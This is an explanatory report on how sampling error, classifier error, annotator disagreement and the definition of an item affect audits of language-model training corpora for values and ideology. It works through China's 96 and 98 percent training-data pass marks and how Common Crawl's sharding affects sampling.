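# Sampling, classifier error and human disagreement in audits of training data for values and ideology

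## What a corpus value audit measures and where its errors come from

Large language models learn from text in several stages, and audits of values concern two of them. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents called the pretraining corpus. It may include web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and forum posts. In a later stage, called alignment, developers often adjust the model with a preference dataset. Each entry typically contains a prompt, two candidate answers and a judgement about which answer is better. A pretraining corpus reflects the views of the people who wrote the documents, while a preference dataset reflects the views of the people or models that judged the answers.

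A corpus value audit examines a training dataset for the ideologies, values or viewpoints that its documents express. The result is usually a percentage. Some audits have counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and one government has written a numerical pass mark into an audit rule. In each case the auditor wants to estimate the prevalence, which is the true share of documents in the corpus that have the property in question.

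Nobody observes the prevalence directly, because the corpora are too large to read. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open English-language corpus of about 4.4 billion documents, or roughly three trillion tokens (the words and word fragments into which a model splits text). Some 3.7 billion of the documents are web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the full archive holds around 250 billion pages. Preference datasets are much smaller, since somebody has to produce each judgement.

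At one minute per document, reading Dolma would take about 36,000 people a year of full-time work. Software is faster, and Soldaini and colleagues estimate that they could run a set of simple filters over 200 terabytes of raw text in about five days on a single machine with 192 virtual processors. Recognising an ideology takes a subtler classifier, often a language model with written instructions, and running one over billions of documents is expensive. So auditors usually run the classifier on a random sample and ask people to label a smaller number of documents by hand, called the validation set, to find out how often the classifier is right.

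An audit's percentage can be wrong for four reasons. The sample may by chance contain too many or too few of the relevant documents. The classifier mislabels some documents. The people whose labels serve as the standard also make mistakes, and they disagree with one another. And the audit may define the value differently from how a reader understands it. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. Labelling more documents by hand gives a better measurement of the classifier's mistakes, and having more people label each document reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but more data can't resolve a difference over the definition.

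### The luck of the draw

Suppose for now that every label is correct. An auditor draws 20 documents at random and finds that two have the property, an observed share of 10 percent. The standard way to show how far this could be from the true prevalence is the exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower limit is the prevalence at which two or more hits in 20 would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. Its upper limit is the prevalence at which two or fewer hits would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time. Lu (2020) works through this case in *Estimating Instrument Performance* and gets a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 31.7 percent. The 95 percent means that if auditors repeated the procedure many times, with a fresh sample each time, at least 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain the true prevalence.

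An auditor often needs only one limit of a confidence interval, for instance to show that a corpus contains no more than a certain amount of some kind of content. A one-sided limit is called a confidence bound. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a 90 percent interval of 7.1 to 40.1 percent for four hits in 20. The interval allows a 5 percent risk of error at each end, so 40.1 percent is also a 95 percent upper bound.

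Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many documents. With 100 hits in 1,000 documents, the observed share is again 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval narrows to about 8.2 to 12.0 percent. The size of the corpus does not affect the interval as long as the sample is a small part of it. A random sample of 1,000 documents gives as precise an estimate for Dolma as for a corpus a thousandth of the size. These calculations assume that the auditor draws documents independently and that each document has the same chance of being chosen.

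### What a classifier does to the count

Two numbers describe how accurately a classifier identifies documents with a given property. Its sensitivity (or recall) is the share of documents with the property that it correctly flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of documents without the property that it wrongly flags. Medical statisticians, who developed most of this theory for diagnostic tests, more often quote the specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

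The flagged share is the share of all documents that the classifier labels as having the property. Flags come from two places, correct hits among the documents that have the property and false alarms among those that lack it, so:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

An audit might run a classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and a 5 percent false-positive rate on one million documents, 1 percent of which contain the target content. Such a classifier would be respectable for subtle political or moral content.

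| | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The flagged share is 5.85 percent, almost six times the prevalence. Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flagged documents have the property. This proportion, called the precision, is about 15 percent here.

Documents without the property outnumber those with it by 99 to one, so even an ordinary classifier with a small error rate on the first group and a high hit rate on the second produces more false flags than correct ones. If the same classifier were run on a corpus with a prevalence of 30 percent, it would produce 270,000 correct flags and 35,000 false ones, for a precision of about 89 percent. Precision falls as the property becomes rarer, which is called the base-rate effect. A precision figure measured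 on one corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision on another in which the property is more or less common.

Classifier errors can make the flagged share too high or too low, depending on how common the property is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for language models that grade other models' answers, where the arithmetic is the same. The flagged share is too high when the true prevalence is below a certain threshold, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when it is above that threshold. The threshold is the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For the classifier in the table, it is 5 / (5 + 10), or one third. Most properties that worry auditors are rarer than that, so raw flagged shares will tend to overstate their prevalence.

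A bigger sample does not correct for classifier error. Suppose the million documents in the table are a random sample from a much larger corpus. A 95 percent binomial interval around the flagged share then runs from about 5.80 to 5.90 percent, while the true prevalence is 1 percent. The interval is valid for the share of documents that this classifier would flag, but not for the share that have the property. Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions* that a simple binomial interval is not enough once a classifier supplies the labels.

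### Working back to the prevalence

If the auditor knows the two error rates, the identity can run backwards. Multiplying out its right-hand side gives the false-positive rate plus (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × prevalence. Subtract the false-positive rate from both sides, divide by the bracket, and the prevalence stands alone:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

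For the million documents this is (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which gives the correct 1 percent. The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* and called the raw frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is.

When a property is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. With the flagged share still at 5.85 percent, an auditor who assumes a false-positive rate of 4 percent gets a prevalence of about 2.2 percent, more than double the true value, while one who assumes 6 percent gets −0.2 percent. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) interpret such impossible results as a sign of either chance variation or assumed error rates that are wrong for the data, since no prevalence could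 have produced that flagged share with those error rates.

Auditors estimate the error rates from a validation set, which is also a sample, so the variance of the corrected prevalence comes from the main sample, the validation documents that have the property, and those that lack it. Edwards and colleagues give an example from medicine. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3 percent. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected women and one of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. About four fifths of the variance comes from the small sample of 32 uninfected women, so testing thousands more people in the main survey would hardly have made the estimate more precise.

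The same thing happens with documents. If an auditor measures the 5 percent false-positive rate on 1,000 hand-labelled documents without the property, the corrected estimate for the million-document sample is 1 percent, with a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error would still be about 0.8 points if the auditor ran the classifier on a billion documents instead. As Lee and colleagues note, once the classified sample is very large, the validation set alone determines the width of the interval. The auditor would need well over 60,000 hand-labelled documents without the property to reduce the standard error to 0.1 points, which is more than most budgets allow.

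These errors grow when the classifier is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity minus false-positive rate. That difference is 0.85 in the example, but only 0.2 for a classifier with 60 percent sensitivity and a 40 percent false-positive rate. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error in the numerator by five. If the difference is zero, the classifier flags documents with and without the target content at the same rate, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate prevalence.

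The correction also needs error rates that hold for the documents under audit, and rates borrowed from elsewhere may not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge whether two other models had answered exam questions correctly. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.38 for the first model's answers and 0.09, which is close to guessing, for the second's. In the same case study, a comparison that applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. An auditor takes a similar risk by applying error rates measured on news articles to forum posts, or by using a single pair of error rates to compare left-wing with right-wing documents. Error whose rate depends on the dialect, group or viewpoint of the text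 is called differential error.

### When the people who label disagree

So far this section has treated the hand labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human disagreement is either absent or resolved by some agreed procedure. This is a strong assumption for ideology and values. Human labellers have their own sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the identity applies to them just as it does to software. Suppose they catch 90 percent of the documents with the property but wrongly mark 2 percent of the rest. At a true prevalence of 1 percent, they would mark 2.9 percent of the corpus. A classifier estimate corrected against their labels would then converge on 2.9 percent, and a larger sample or validation set would not remove the error.

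When researchers have no independent record of the correct labels, they measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same documents separately give the same labels. The simplest measure, the percentage of documents on which two people agree, is misleading when the property is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, gives the example of a text of about 19,000 words, of which about 200 belong to the category of interest. If two annotators each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on 98 percent of the text's words.

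Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For Artstein's two annotators, kappa is about −0.01. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio work through a less extreme case in which two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

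| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Coder B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if each coder assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Both would say "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so chance agreement is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means that 70 percent agreement is only about a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

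Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It differs from Cohen's kappa in three ways. It estimates chance from the pooled labels of all coders, ignoring who gave which label. It works with any number of coders and with missing labels. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale from far left to far right, for example, an auditor can make a gap of four points weigh sixteen times as much as a gap of one. With only two categories and no weighting, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close, and alpha for the table above is 0.34. Fleiss's kappa also pools the labels and allows more than two coders, but it treats all disagreements alike. Papers often call both Cohen's and Fleiss's versions just "kappa".

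Computational linguists conventionally accept an agreement score above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower scores in some circumstances, but a single score can hide disagreement on part of the data. Artstein describes four annotators who rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Their overall alpha was 0.79, but it was only 0.10 on the replies in which the character dodged the question, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell dodges from real answers, which was enough to raise the overall score, but they could not reliably tell a good dodge from a bad one. The same problem can arise when annotators label a corpus for political content. Most web pages have no politics in them, so annotators may agree on recipes and product listings but disagree on the political pages.

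Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong because, as Artstein and Poesio point out of witnesses, they can share a prejudice. Two groups of five annotators, each from a different political background, may each reach an alpha of 0.9 on the same immigration articles while giving many of them opposite labels. Adding annotators from the same background would make a wrong label look more reliable without correcting it.

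### What counts as an instance

Such a split may come from the two groups applying different definitions rather than from error. Soldaini and colleagues encountered this problem while building Dolma. Like most developers, they used quality filters, which are programs that score web pages and keep those good enough for training. In a footnote, they object to the name because such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". They also note that toxicity has no single definition, that definitions vary with the task and the curator's social identity, and that annotators' beliefs affect what they mark as toxic.

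Before anyone labels a document, auditors have to decide what counts as expressing a value. They have to decide whether an article expresses extremism if it quotes an extremist at length in order to criticise him, whether support for a national health service is left-wing in Britain, where conservatives share it, and whether one sentence is enough to mark a long document. Different answers define different properties, each with its own prevalence, and the binomial interval around each estimate will look equally precise.

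What an audit measures also depends on whether it counts documents or tokens. Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, supplies 56,000 of Dolma's documents, averaging about 107,000 tokens each. Posts from the discussion site Reddit average fewer than 240 tokens. An audit that counts documents gives a book the same weight as a Reddit post, though the average book supplies more than 400 times as much text to train on. The books make up about one part in 80,000 of the corpus by document count and about one part in 500 by tokens. If the values being audited appeared in all of these books and nowhere else, counting tokens would give a share about 150 times higher than counting documents, even if every document were labelled correctly.

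## China's pass mark for training data

China's national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI services sets a numerical pass mark for training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Under its assessment method, people check at least 4,000 random items of each type of training data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Keyword lists or classifiers then check at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

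In their introduction, the drafters write that generative AI has brought many new cybersecurity risks and that safety baselines are urgently necessary. They are concerned mainly with services that have "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", and they want the standard to support the procedure for filing such services with regulators. Their idea of safety includes political content. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated a draft companion standard as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. The preface to the translation describes this idea of safety as covering physical safety and disinformation, but also the censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. The Wall Street Journal, in a December 2025 report carried by Magzter, linked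 the rules to the Chinese government's fear that chatbots could lead people to question Party rule.

### The checks and the list of risks

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Violation of socialist core values (8) | Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; incitement of separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability; promotion of terrorism or extremism; promotion of ethnic hatred; promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other content prohibited by law |
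| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringement of intellectual property; breach of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violation of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; unauthorised use of a likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
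| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical information (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that cannot help the user |

The socialist core values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The audit counts only items that violate these values, so a corpus could pass even if none of its documents supported any of them.

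An item is "qualified" if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 2025 standard gives this definition in a clause on model outputs. However, the standard builds on a technical document, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), which applies the same definition to training data. To comply, a company must pass both the human check and the software check. Before either check, it must filter all of its training data for "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means the 29 types in the first four groups. It must also reject any source, such as a website or an open dataset, if more than 5 percent of the content is of this kind.

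The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), or GB/T 45652-2025, is the final version of the companion standard. It has the same 96 and 98 percent pass marks.

Neither standard defines an item, so a company could count each web page as an item, or each paragraph. If every page has 20 paragraphs and 10 percent of pages contain one offending paragraph, the text fails when the company counts pages, because only 90 percent qualify, but passes when it counts paragraphs, because 99.5 percent qualify.

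### How often the human check passes

Suppose the company draws exactly 4,000 items at random and labels every one correctly. It passes if at most 160 are unqualified. When the true prevalence of unqualified items is p, the chance of passing is the binomial probability of 160 or fewer:

chance of passing = sum over k from 0 to 160 of C(4000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(4000 − k)

Here C(4000, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 4,000. Plotting this chance against the prevalence gives the pass curve, which statisticians call the operating characteristic curve. Some points on it are:

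| True prevalence of unqualified items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 3.75% | 81% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.25% | 23% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

The curve falls steeply, so chance in sampling is likely to change the result only for corpora with a prevalence between about 3.5 and 4.5 percent. A sample of 4,000 items is plenty for a rule of this kind. One person could read 4,000 text documents in about 67 hours, at a minute each.

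A sample that only just passes, with 160 unqualified items in 4,000, does not show that the prevalence is below 4 percent, because the 95 percent upper confidence bound is about 4.55 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the rule would have to allow no more than 139 unqualified items.

Repeated sampling would weaken the check further, and the standard does not limit how many samples a company may draw. A corpus at 4.5 percent passes one time in 15, but a company that drew ten separate samples would have about an even chance of passing at least once. On the other hand, a company with several types of data must pass for each. If text, images, audio and video are all at 3.5 percent, the chance of passing all four human checks is about 85 percent.

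### When the checkers make mistakes

The pass curve applies to the share of items that the checkers flag, which equals the true prevalence of unqualified items only if the checkers make no mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean items, a corpus with no unqualified items would pass only 0.2 percent of the time.

Missed items make a corpus more likely to pass. If checkers never flag a clean item but catch only half of the unqualified ones, a corpus in which 7 percent of items are unqualified will have 3.5 percent flagged on average and will pass 96 percent of the time. Even at 7.8 percent, it would pass more often than not.

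The next table shows, for checkers of different accuracy, the true prevalence at which a corpus has a roughly even chance of passing. It uses the flagged-share formula from the previous section.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True prevalence at which a corpus passes about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 3% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 5% | none: even a clean corpus almost always fails |
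| 50% | 0% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 2% | 4.2% |

Checkers with 50 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false-positive rate miss half of what they are looking for, but the effective limit is close to the official one because their false positives nearly offset their misses. These errors would not offset each other in a corpus with a different mix of risks. A larger sample would make the pass curve steeper but leave it centred on the same wrong prevalence.

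Some risks on the list are also hard to see in the data. A reader can recognise pornography, but often can't tell whether a paragraph discloses a trade secret or whether the person in a photograph agreed to its use. Sensitivity for such risks is probably low even when readers are careful. Political risks are more often hard to define. Two people can both understand an article about a failed government project and disagree about whether it harms the national image.

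An auditor could look for such disagreement by having two people check the same 4,000 items. Suppose each flags 160, but only 80 of these are the same items. The corpus would just pass on either person's labels alone. The two agree on 96 percent of all items, though their kappa is only 0.48. The rule does not specify how to combine their labels. If the company counts an item as unqualified when either person flags it, the total is 240 items, or 6 percent, and the corpus fails. If it requires both flags, the total is 80 items, or 2 percent, and the corpus passes.

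GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652 do not require a second checker, an agreement score or an estimate of the checkers' error rates in these spot checks. GB/T 45654 does require companies to train and test their annotators, who label or write examples for training, and to have someone else review their work. It does not apply these rules to the people who carry out the 4,000-item check.

A third standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, sets further requirements for annotation. When annotators disagree on an item's label, an arbitrator makes and records the final decision. At least one reviewer must approve every item meant to make the model's answers safer, and the company must discard a batch if more than 5 percent of these items fail the safety check.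 This standard has no agreement score either. Arbitration gives each disputed item a single label but does not show whether another arbitrator would have chosen the same one.

### The software check

Sampling error is negligible in the software check. Ten percent of a corpus the size of Dolma would be about 440 million documents. If the software flagged about 2 percent of them, the standard error would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

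A classifier with a false-positive rate above 2 percent will fail a perfectly clean corpus, whatever the sample size. A rate of 2 percent is not especially high for subtle content. Keyword lists are particularly likely to flag news and history wrongly, because an article that condemns a terrorist attack uses many of the same words as one that praises it.

A weak detector can also make the check too lenient. If a keyword list catches 20 percent of unqualified items and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest, a corpus would pass with up to about 7.7 percent of its items unqualified. The standard sets a minimum size for the keyword list but no minimum accuracy. The list should have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each type of discrimination, and the company should update it weekly. The standard sets no minimum number of entries for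 commercial violations or violations of other people's rights. Classifiers should cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no minimum sensitivity or maximum false-positive rate for them.

The drafters do not explain why the software mark is stricter than the human one. If both methods were accurate, the human check would be almost redundant, since a corpus with 2 percent prevalence would practically never fail it. The two marks would be consistent if the software caught half of what people catch and raised no false alarms, but a company would need a validation set to know whether its software meets those conditions.

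The check can also be circular. The company must filter its data before training and may use keywords and classifiers to do so. The standard does not prohibit using the same ones again for the check. If a company deletes everything its classifier flags, then runs the same classifier with the same settings on what remains, it will get a qualified rate of 100 percent. This happens even if the classifier has a high false-positive rate, because the filter has already removed the false alarms along with the correct hits. The result gives no information about the items the classifier missed, which only a different detector or a human reader could find.

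### One mark for 31 risks

The pass mark applies to all 31 risks combined. If 3.5 percent of the items in a corpus incite separatism and the rest are clean, the corpus passes the human check 96 percent of the time. If each of the 31 risks affects a different 0.15 percent of the items, the total is 4.65 percent and the corpus passes only about 3 percent of the time, although it contains less than a twentieth as much separatist content.

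A failing result is just as hard to interpret, because the unqualified items might be political content, pornography, pirated novels or leaked phone numbers. So the qualified rate doesn't measure a corpus's ideology, even though the first group on the list is about values.

The company could learn more from the same labels by reporting each risk separately, which the spot-check rule does not require. If 20 of the 4,000 items promoted ethnic hatred, the estimate would be 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.3 to 0.8 percent. The sample is too small to measure much rarer content. A risk that never appears among the 4,000 items could still be present in up to about 0.07 percent of the corpus.

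### The limit on sources

The standard sets no minimum sample size for checking sources against the 5 percent limit. The company must assess a random sample from each source before collecting its data and verify another afterwards, by hand, by keyword or by classifier. An inspector later reviews at least 10 percent of the company's records of these assessments.

Whether a source passes depends heavily on the sample size. If the company checks 100 items from each source and labels them correctly, a source passes with up to five unqualified items. A source in which 8 percent of items are unqualified would pass about 18 percent of the time. It would pass about 52 percent of the time with a sample of 20 items, and almost never with 1,000. Small samples can also exclude acceptable sources. A source with 3 percent unqualified items would fail a 100-item check about 8 percent of the time.

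The second check helps if the company draws a fresh sample for it. The 8 percent source has about a 3 percent chance of passing both checks with 100 items each time. But if the company uses the same weak keyword list both times, the second check will miss the same kinds of content as the first.

Checking every source by hand would be a large job for a web corpus, where each domain name can count as a source. GB/T 45652 would reduce the number by requiring each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources for Chinese text, for example. Web corpora usually draw on far more sites, so companies may be treating a whole crawl or a supplier's dataset as one source. The 5 percent limit would then apply to the average of the collection, and a much worse website inside it could go unnoticed.

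The source limit is also looser than the pass mark for the whole corpus. If every source had a prevalence of 4.9 percent and the company removed nothing after collection, every source would pass, but the combined corpus would almost always fail the human check. The rules therefore rely on filtering between collection and training to lower the prevalence.

### From technical document to national standard

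The percentages are older than the national standard. They appear in SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in October 2023. That draft required companies to blacklist any source with over 5 percent illegal and unhealthy content. In TC260-003, the final version of February 2024, the committee kept the percentages but replaced the blacklist with the separate checks before and after collection.

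The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), a draft published that May, was the first step in turning the document into a national standard. It moved the pass marks from the requirements to an annex.

| Document | Where the 96 and 98 percent marks appear | What the 4,000 items represent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of TC260-003, October 2023 | Requirements | The whole corpus |
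| TC260-003, February 2024 | Requirements | The whole corpus |
| Draft national standard, May 2024 | Annex "for reference" | The whole corpus |
| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Annex "for reference" | Each type of data |
| GB/T 45652, April 2025 | Evaluation methods in the main text | The whole corpus |

The change from sampling the whole corpus to sampling each type of data makes the check more demanding. If a corpus is nine tenths text and one tenth images, with a prevalence of 1 percent in the text and 20 percent in the images, the combined prevalence is 2.9 percent. A sample from the whole corpus would almost certainly pass, but a separate sample of 4,000 images would certainly fail. The two standards of April 2025 differ on this point, so a company could pass one and fail the other.

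The numbers in GB/T 45654 are not all equally binding. The main text requires filtering and sets the source limit, while the 4,000-item check is in the annex, among the reference methods. The prefix GB/T also means that the national standard is recommended, not mandatory. In practice, the filing procedure gives the rules more force than these labels suggest. Under TC260-003, a company assesses itself or hires a third party, and submits the report when it files. If it assesses itself, the people responsible for the company, the assessment and its legal review must sign the report. Failing an item does not automatically end the process, because the company may show that another measure achieves the same effect or submit a plan to meet the requirement later.

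GB/T 45652 adds a check that is stricter in one respect. An assessor draws at least 1,000 items from data the company has already filtered. None may contain illegal or unhealthy information, unless the company has recorded the item and kept it out of training. Without that exception, a corpus would pass a 1,000-item check at least half the time only if fewer than about 0.07 percent of its items contained such information. With the exception, the check mainly tests whether the company's records account for the bad items that remain.

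The same standard recommends, but does not require, a "value alignment" check for fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets used to adapt a model after pretraining. In this check, companies identify and deal with data that conflict with human values or ethics. The standard sets no sample size or pass mark for it.

### Enforcement and later rules

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. According to gmt8press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), the rules would require companies to train on datasets that conform to the core socialist values and embody traditional Chinese culture, which is different from limiting prohibited content. The summary gives no percentage. An auditor would need a definition of conformity before counting anything, because a recipe, for example,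 neither violates the core values nor obviously embodies them.

The regulator has also inspected training data. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) announced a four-month campaign in April that would examine, among other things, the security of training datasets. By July the authorities had removed more than 14,000 AI products and nine illegal open-source datasets, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* (2026). In September the regulator said that services including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had tightened their review of training content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). None of these announcements gives a qualified rate or mentions a corpus that failed the 96 percent check, so they show pressure on companies but not how the pass mark works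 in practice. In its introduction to the translation of GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

The cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security inspected AI models and services that had completed filing or registration, and found faults in the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 percent of the companies. The bureau stressed that filing is an entry procedure and not proof of safety. A December 2026 report in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao, *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*, adds that leading developers had left the vetting and training of outsourced annotators entirely to suppliers, without supervision. A developer that relies on the same suppliers for its 4,000-item check has no good way of knowing how often the checkers are wrong.

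## How the sample is drawn: documents, websites and file shards

The confidence intervals and pass curves so far assume that auditors draw documents independently, each with the same chance of selection. Developers store large corpora in big files called shards, often thousands of them, and taking some whole shards is easier than picking out single documents. Auditors have also searched for documents by keyword, and some have counted everything instead of sampling. The method affects how precise the result is, and sometimes which documents it describes.

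### One pass through the corpus

A program can draw a uniform random sample from a corpus that is too large to hold in memory, even without knowing in advance how many documents there are. The usual method is reservoir sampling. For a sample of 200,000 documents, it works like this:

1. Put the first 200,000 documents in numbered places. This is the reservoir.
2. For each later document, pick a random whole number between 1 and the document's position in the corpus. For the millionth document, pick a number between 1 and 1,000,000.
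3. If the number is 200,000 or less, put the new document in that place and discard the old one. Otherwise, skip the new document.
4. At the end of the corpus, the reservoir is the sample.

The millionth document has a 20 percent chance of entering the reservoir. Each document already there has a one in a million chance of being replaced at that step, which lowers every earlier document's chance of being in the sample to exactly 20 percent. The same adjustment happens at each step, so all the documents read so far have an equal chance of being in the sample.

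Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used this method to draw about 200,000 documents from each of several corpora. A language model then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. To check the sampling, they drew two samples from Dolma. In the first, of 100,000 documents, the model labelled 4.1 percent left-leaning and 1.5 percent right-leaning. In the second, of 200,000, the shares were 4.3 and 1.6 percent. The left-leaning shares differ by 0.2 points, or about two and a half standard errors. That is slightly more than chance usually produces, though rounding may exaggerate it, and it is small compared with the gap between left and right. The check can't detect classifier errors, because the same model labelled both samples.

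The drawback of reservoir sampling is that the program has to read the whole corpus once. The version of Dolma that Ceron and colleagues sampled takes up 22.4 terabytes.

### Why neighbouring documents are alike

Taking a few whole shards avoids most of that reading. A shard is as good as any other random sample if developers assigned documents to shards at random, but documents in the same shard may come from the same website, crawl or source. Pages from one website share authors, an editorial line and often a template. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found clusters of near-identical pages in C4, a widely used web corpus, including pages from a phone directory that each listed a different number. Political text is also concentrated on certain sites. Ceron and colleagues found that the blog hosts BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more of the political text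 in Dolma than any other source.

Many auditors start from Common Crawl, whose October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. The crawler fetches pages in 100 batches, called segments, and stores each segment in hundreds of files. Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, asked whether a single file was a uniform random sample of the crawl, and Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl replied that it was not. The crawler keeps up to 100 to 200 pages from the same host together in one segment, because it has to look up the host's address and read its rules for crawlers before fetching pages. It then shuffles the segment's pages across its files. Nagel advised choosing files at random to get a random sample. This works much better than taking one segment, because the shuffle scatters a small site's pages over many files.

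In *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, Thompson (2024) measured how much the segments differ. One rare file type appeared 37,414 times in a 2019 crawl, or about 374 times per segment on average. Random assignment would have put roughly 335 to 415 in most segments. One segment had 354, one had two and one had none. Segments resembled the whole crawl more closely on common file types.

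Thompson suggests finding the segments that best match the whole crawl and using them in its place. This is risky for an audit of values, because a segment with a typical mix of file types or languages may have an unusual mix of politics. The auditor also can't compute a valid confidence interval from a segment chosen for being typical. Drawing single pages from Common Crawl's index is safer, and a reply in the forum thread *List of 1,000 websites* links to a ready-made query for this.

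*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that Common Crawl is itself a sample of the web, and that its published statistics don't model what it is sampling. This is a problem for claims about the web, but not for an audit that only describes the pages in a corpus.

### The design effect

The design effect is how many times larger the variance of an estimate is than under simple random sampling of the same size. When an auditor draws clusters of m documents each, it is:

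design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation, measures how alike documents in the same cluster are on the property being audited. It is 0 when they are no more alike than documents from different clusters, and 1 when either every document in a cluster has the property or none does. The formula takes this form because each document contributes its own variance, plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the other m − 1 documents in its cluster.

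Suppose an auditor draws 200,000 documents in clusters of 100, with ρ = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the sample is about as precise as 34,000 independent documents. The confidence interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the one the binomial formula gives.

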